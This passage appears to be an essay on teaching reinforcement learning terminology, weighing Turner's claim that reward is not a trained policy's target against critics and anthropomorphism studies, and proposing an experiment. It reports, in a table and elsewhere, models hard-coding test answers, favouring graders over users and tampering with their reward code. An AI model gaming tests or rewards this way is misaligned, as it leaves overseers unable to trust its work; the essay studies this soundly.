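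Learners also arrive with assumptions. Roy Pea argued in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming* that beginners from primary school to college tend to assume that the programming language has a hidden mind that can interpret what they mean. In *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence* (2023), one pupil wrote that AI can have its own emotions and personalities, and another cited Jarvis, the computer assistant in the Marvel films. But people can also see too little purpose in a system. *Grounding Insight* (2026), which draws on 816 statements about learning robots, reports that observers often mistook exploration for random behaviour and concluded that the robot wasn't learning.

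Two larger experiments tested human-like wording directly. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, one described in human-like terms and one not. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product described in human-like terms. In the first experiment, however, they chose that product for their own use about 57% of the time when its description portrayed it as something that knows or decides.

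In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 people read about language models or recommendation systems in either human-like or neutral language. The human-like version included the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while the neutral version referred to the mechanisms behind them. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of 13 measures of opinion. For language models alone, the result for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI was inconclusive. Another 97 people, who read articles about the dangers of AI, became less positive about its effect on society and less confident in safety testing.

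The wording of the textbook sentence may still matter despite these results. Hou and colleagues changed the style of their texts but kept the substance the same. To someone who takes the aim reading, "agents maximize reward" is a substantive claim about what a trained system will choose, and substance did change people's views. The results also concern opinions about AI, which are different from predictions about a particular system.

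### Who has made the mistake

Turner's best evidence is his own experience. Throughout his doctorate, he believed that agents aim to maximize reward. He also believed that reinforcement learning tends to create agents and that supervised learning, which trains a network on correct answers, doesn't. He now blames this second belief on vocabulary. Researchers were calling policies "agents" by 1995, long before anyone could have studied whether training a large network with reinforcement learning makes it plan.

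Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, had the opposite background. He had learned the terms "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer" and could repeat them, but he says he didn't understand the point until he read Turner. He admits he made the mistakes Turner describes. These two cases are good evidence that informed people can get this wrong, but they don't show how many do.

The most prominent example is hard to interpret. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, showed a slide at an alignment workshop that Turner took to mean that trained policies will maximize reward by default, even in situations unlike their training. Another commenter, who seems to have heard their exchange, thought Bengio meant only that training is a search for a policy with high reward. Turner disagreed because Bengio's next slide cited the paper by Cohen and colleagues on agents that interfere with their rewards.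 Turner added that Bengio later appeared to back down, in a way that didn't fit the slides, and that he came away confused about Bengio's overall view.

We have only Turner's account of the talk, so we can't be sure what Bengio believed. But two informed people disagreed about whether he was describing the training algorithm or the trained policy, and a conversation with him afterwards didn't settle it. A student who sees such a slide in a lecture has even less information for working out which one is meant.

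Richard Ngo thought fewer people were mistaken than Turner supposed, including in mainstream reinforcement learning, though he agreed that the field paid too little attention to policies that learn the wrong goal. He asked whether Turner's essay implied any specific disagreement with Ajeya Cotra's account of how training could produce a dangerous system. Turner said he had considered checking Cotra's post for errors but decided that offering a new way of thinking would be better received. He missed an opportunity, because marking each step that depends on the aim reading would have let other people check whether Cotra had argued for it or just assumed it.

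Chris van Merwijk suggested how the two sides could disagree without either being foolish. A reader doesn't get an idea from someone's explanation but works it out later. The reader then writes a new explanation, which seems to be the first to contain the idea, and the next reader doesn't get it from that one either. If van Merwijk is right, people will keep overestimating how well their own wording works, so their confidence in it is poor evidence that it works.

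### The opposite mistake

People who ask Turner whether reward hacking proves him wrong have presumably read "Reward is not the optimization target" as predicting that reward hacking would be rare. Turner briefly misread his own essay the same way. Järviniemi worried that his favourable review of the essay had encouraged this misreading. He withdrew the review, then reinstated it with a note that reward-seeking is entirely compatible with the essay and that he considers various forms of it very likely.

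Other readers have concluded that systems don't pursue reward at all. One cited Turner's essay to argue that treating reward as a model's target is technically incorrect. Gwern replied that this was another example of why it was "such a harmful essay". He complained that readers come away believing a stronger claim than the essay supports, even though Turner concedes the argument's limits. The reader then adopted the more moderate view that reward is sometimes, but not always, the target.

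Gwern is right that the essay misled this reader. Nobody has measured how many others it misled or whether their work suffered, so calling it "harmful" is a guess. Turner's belief that the textbook sentence does widespread damage is also a guess. Gwern also claimed in his reply that reward simply is the target for humans and language models, which could lead readers back to the first mistake.

Turner blames the misunderstanding mainly on the broad meaning of "reward hacking", but also on when he wrote the essay. In 2022, prominent people were predicting disaster from reinforcement learning because they assumed it produces reward maximizers by definition. Turner cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's "List of Lethalities" as an example. People who read the essay after language models had started cheating on tests were thinking about a different problem.

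He accepts that an author is responsible for communicating clearly, and doesn't blame the confusion on careless reading alone. His title probably contributed, since it has no qualifications and people cite it far more often than they reread the essay. The note limiting the argument to policy gradient methods came more than a year after publication. In one version of his 2025 follow-up, he concludes flatly that language models are not trying to literally maximize their reward signals. In another, he adds "As best we can tell", which is more consistent with his admission that nobody can reliably test a model's motives.

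### Predictions from the two sentences

The table compares what a beginner would probably predict from each sentence, taken at face value, with what researchers have observed.

| Situation | "Agents maximize reward" | "Reward shapes the policy" | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model can pass tests by hard-coding answers | It hard-codes whenever that scores higher | It hard-codes if training rewarded something similar | Common in some models, rare in others; instructions often reduce it |
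| Grader and user disagree | It sides with the grader | It depends on the training | A late o3 checkpoint favoured the grader more than an early one did |
| A model can write to its own score | It raises the score | It leaves the score alone unless training rewarded similar edits | Well under 1% of trials without reward for tampering; common after such reward |
| No grader is present | It looks for a grader or loses interest in the task | It keeps its trained habits | Some habits persist; reports of cheating conflict |

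"Reward shapes the policy" does better here, but partly because it predicts less. In the second row, students can't use it to make a prediction without knowing how the model was trained, and the public rarely knows much about that. "Agents maximize reward" gives a clear prediction in the first three rows. That prediction is clearly wrong for models that had never earned reward for tampering, but it would have helped a student anticipate that the late o3 checkpoint would follow its grader.

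Neither sentence would prompt a student to ask what the model believes about its grader, although that belief strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept its promise. A teacher who wants students to predict how language models behave has to cover this separately.

### Replacement words

Turner recommends calling a trained system a "policy" unless there is a specific reason to think it is an agent. He compares calling it an "agent" by default to a detective calling a suspect "criminal" before investigating. "Policy" is already a standard term, and he reported using it for a month without trouble.

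His colleagues know both words, but a beginner who searches only for "policy" will miss much of the literature. "Policy" also cannot always replace "agent". If five robots run copies of the same network, there are five agents but only one policy. Steven Byrnes pointed out that in AlphaZero, researchers use "policy network" for one component, while the system's moves also depend on a search. Sutton and Barto's definition allows a policy to include a search, so calling the whole system a policy is correct, but it would confuse someone who has just learned the narrower use.

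Replacing "agent" with "policy" may not prevent the mistake either. Students in OpenAI's course already learn that people say the policy is "trying to maximize reward". Byrnes would rather keep "agent" and remind students that an agent in this sense needn't plan ahead and is often closer to a bundle of reactions to situations. He thinks changing widely used terms has major downsides, and he's probably right for a course that sends students to the research literature.

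Turner also prefers "reinforcement" to "reward", because "reward" suggests pleasure and therefore something a system would seek. Byrnes tried the substitution but had trouble with negative rewards, because in psychology "negative reinforcement" means strengthening a behaviour by removing something unpleasant. If the cleaning robot gets a reward of −1 for binning a can, the update makes binning less likely, but a psychology student told that the robot received negative reinforcement would expect binning to become more likely. Psychologists call this "punishment", which has the same emotional associations as "reward". Turner agreed that "reward" is hard to avoid here.

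A positive number doesn't always reinforce, either. Many policy gradient methods first subtract a baseline b, often an estimate of the average reward, to make learning more stable:

Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇log π(a|s)

If the average reward b is 5 and an action earns a reward r of 1, the factor r − b is −4 and the action becomes less likely. Calling r "the reinforcement" would then be wrong. Some older papers do use "reinforcement function", but students also need to recognise "reward function", "reward model" and "reward hacking", so they would have to learn the new term in addition to the existing ones.

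His third suggestion, "reinforcement-maximizing policy" for "optimal policy", seems the weakest. "Optimal" can sound like praise, as he says, and a student may forget that it means optimal according to a possibly faulty reward function. But the new phrase describes the policy as a maximizer, which is the impression he wants to avoid. Byrnes found it odd because he associates reinforcement with updates, and an optimal policy has stopped changing. "The policy with the highest expected return" is longer but clearer, and a teacher can add that textbooks call it the optimal policy.

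The most useful change is to say that the algorithm does the maximizing. A teacher could say, "The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise expected reward. The trained policy may or may not aim at reward." This keeps the standard terms, and the second sentence guards against both mistakes. "Raise" is also more accurate than "maximize", since an algorithm can easily fall short of the highest possible reward.

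The two-sentence wording has drawbacks. One commenter on Turner's 2025 post says "RL makes the AI want to get reward" all the time, meaning only that the AI does things an untampered reward function would score highly. He would switch to an alternative that felt natural and wasn't much longer, but two sentences may not qualify. "May or may not" is also too cautious for a planner that compares predicted rewards, since it does aim at reward as it predicts it. The wording also leaves out the people who chose the reward. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *How anthropomorphism hinders AI education* warns that human-like descriptions distract learners from the people who design AI systems, and a description that mentions only an algorithm could do the same. Starting the sentence with "Developers use an algorithm that..." fixes this.

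Banning talk of goals altogether would be a mistake. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport writes in *Anthropomorphism* that personifying computers and processes helps him think, much as drawing pictures does, but that understanding an algorithm requires mathematics. Biology teachers have a similar problem with evolution. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize* argues that suppressing talk of purpose in class is likely to fail, because students go on thinking that way without guidance.

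Kampourakis (2020), in *Students' "teleological misconceptions" in evolution education*, argues that such explanations aren't inherently wrong, since natural selection does explain a feature by what it does. The problem, he argues, is the intuition that nature is designed. Reinforcement learning does have designers, so the parallel is loose, but it can help a teacher. "The rover drives right because driving right earned reward" is a good explanation of how the habit arose, but it would be a mistake to infer from it that the rover has reward in mind when it drives.

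Teaching materials on alignment don't always make this difference clear. Van Roy introduces reward hacking with King Midas, whose genie grants his wish exactly as worded, with terrible results. The story works well if the genie stands for the training algorithm and the golden touch for the trained policy, because the touch turns things to gold without wanting gold. But a student could just as easily think the genie is the trained system. An introductory chapter for alignment students starts more carefully and sets out to distinguish what a system is rewarded for from the objectives it might pursue. But it then defines reward hacking as an agent exploiting loopholes to maximize its reward, which could blur that distinction.

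### A test of two wordings

A randomized experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers would recruit people about to start an AI course who know nothing about reinforcement learning. Everyone would read the same short lesson, except that wherever it describes the aim of training, half would read "The agent learns to maximize its reward" and half "The training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise expected reward". Neither version would mention what trained policies want, so the experiment would test only the wording.

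Participants would then read descriptions of real experiments, without names or results, and estimate how likely each system was to do whatever brought more reward. In three of them, the system mostly didn't:

1. the game-playing policy whose coin had moved
2. the maze policy that collected useless keys
3. the Claude model that could edit its reward code

In the other three it often did:

1. the late o3 checkpoint deciding whether to keep a promise
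2. the same checkpoint with a hint that an odd number would score
3. the small model whose grade for its own summary was its reward

The main result for each person would be

D = average estimate for the second three − average estimate for the first three

Someone who gives the same answer every time, whether 80% or 10%, gets D = 0. Someone who averages 20% on the first three and 70% on the second three gets D = 50. This matters because a new wording might just make people more sceptical about reward-seeking everywhere. If it lowered every estimate by 15 points, learners would do better on the moved coin and worse on the promise, but D wouldn't change. Researchers should also report how far the estimates were from the observed rates, since both averages can be inaccurate even when D is high.

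The number of people needed for each wording is roughly

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of D, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and the two constants give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 25 points and δ is 5, n is about 392, so the experiment would need nearly 800 people, about as many as Hou and colleagues had. Their study also has a flaw to avoid. They excluded people who did badly on a reading test taken after the articles, which left 175 of 200 readers of the human-like text about language models but only 162 of 200 readers of the neutral one. If one wording is harder to follow, exclusions like these can hide its cost, so the main analysis should keep everyone.

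Half the people in each group could also do an exercise adapted from *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions*. In the original, biology students judge whether a statement about purpose suits its context. They should accept "a person exercises in order to get bigger muscles" but reject "a virus mutated in order to become more contagious". Students of reinforcement learning could judge "The algorithm changed the policy in order to raise expected reward" and "The rover drove right in order to get its reward".

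Researchers should ask for new predictions at the end of the course, because Hou and colleagues note that wording may have effects only after long exposure. If the exercise raised D by 20 points and the new wording raised it by 2, teachers could keep the textbook sentence and spend ten minutes on the exercise.
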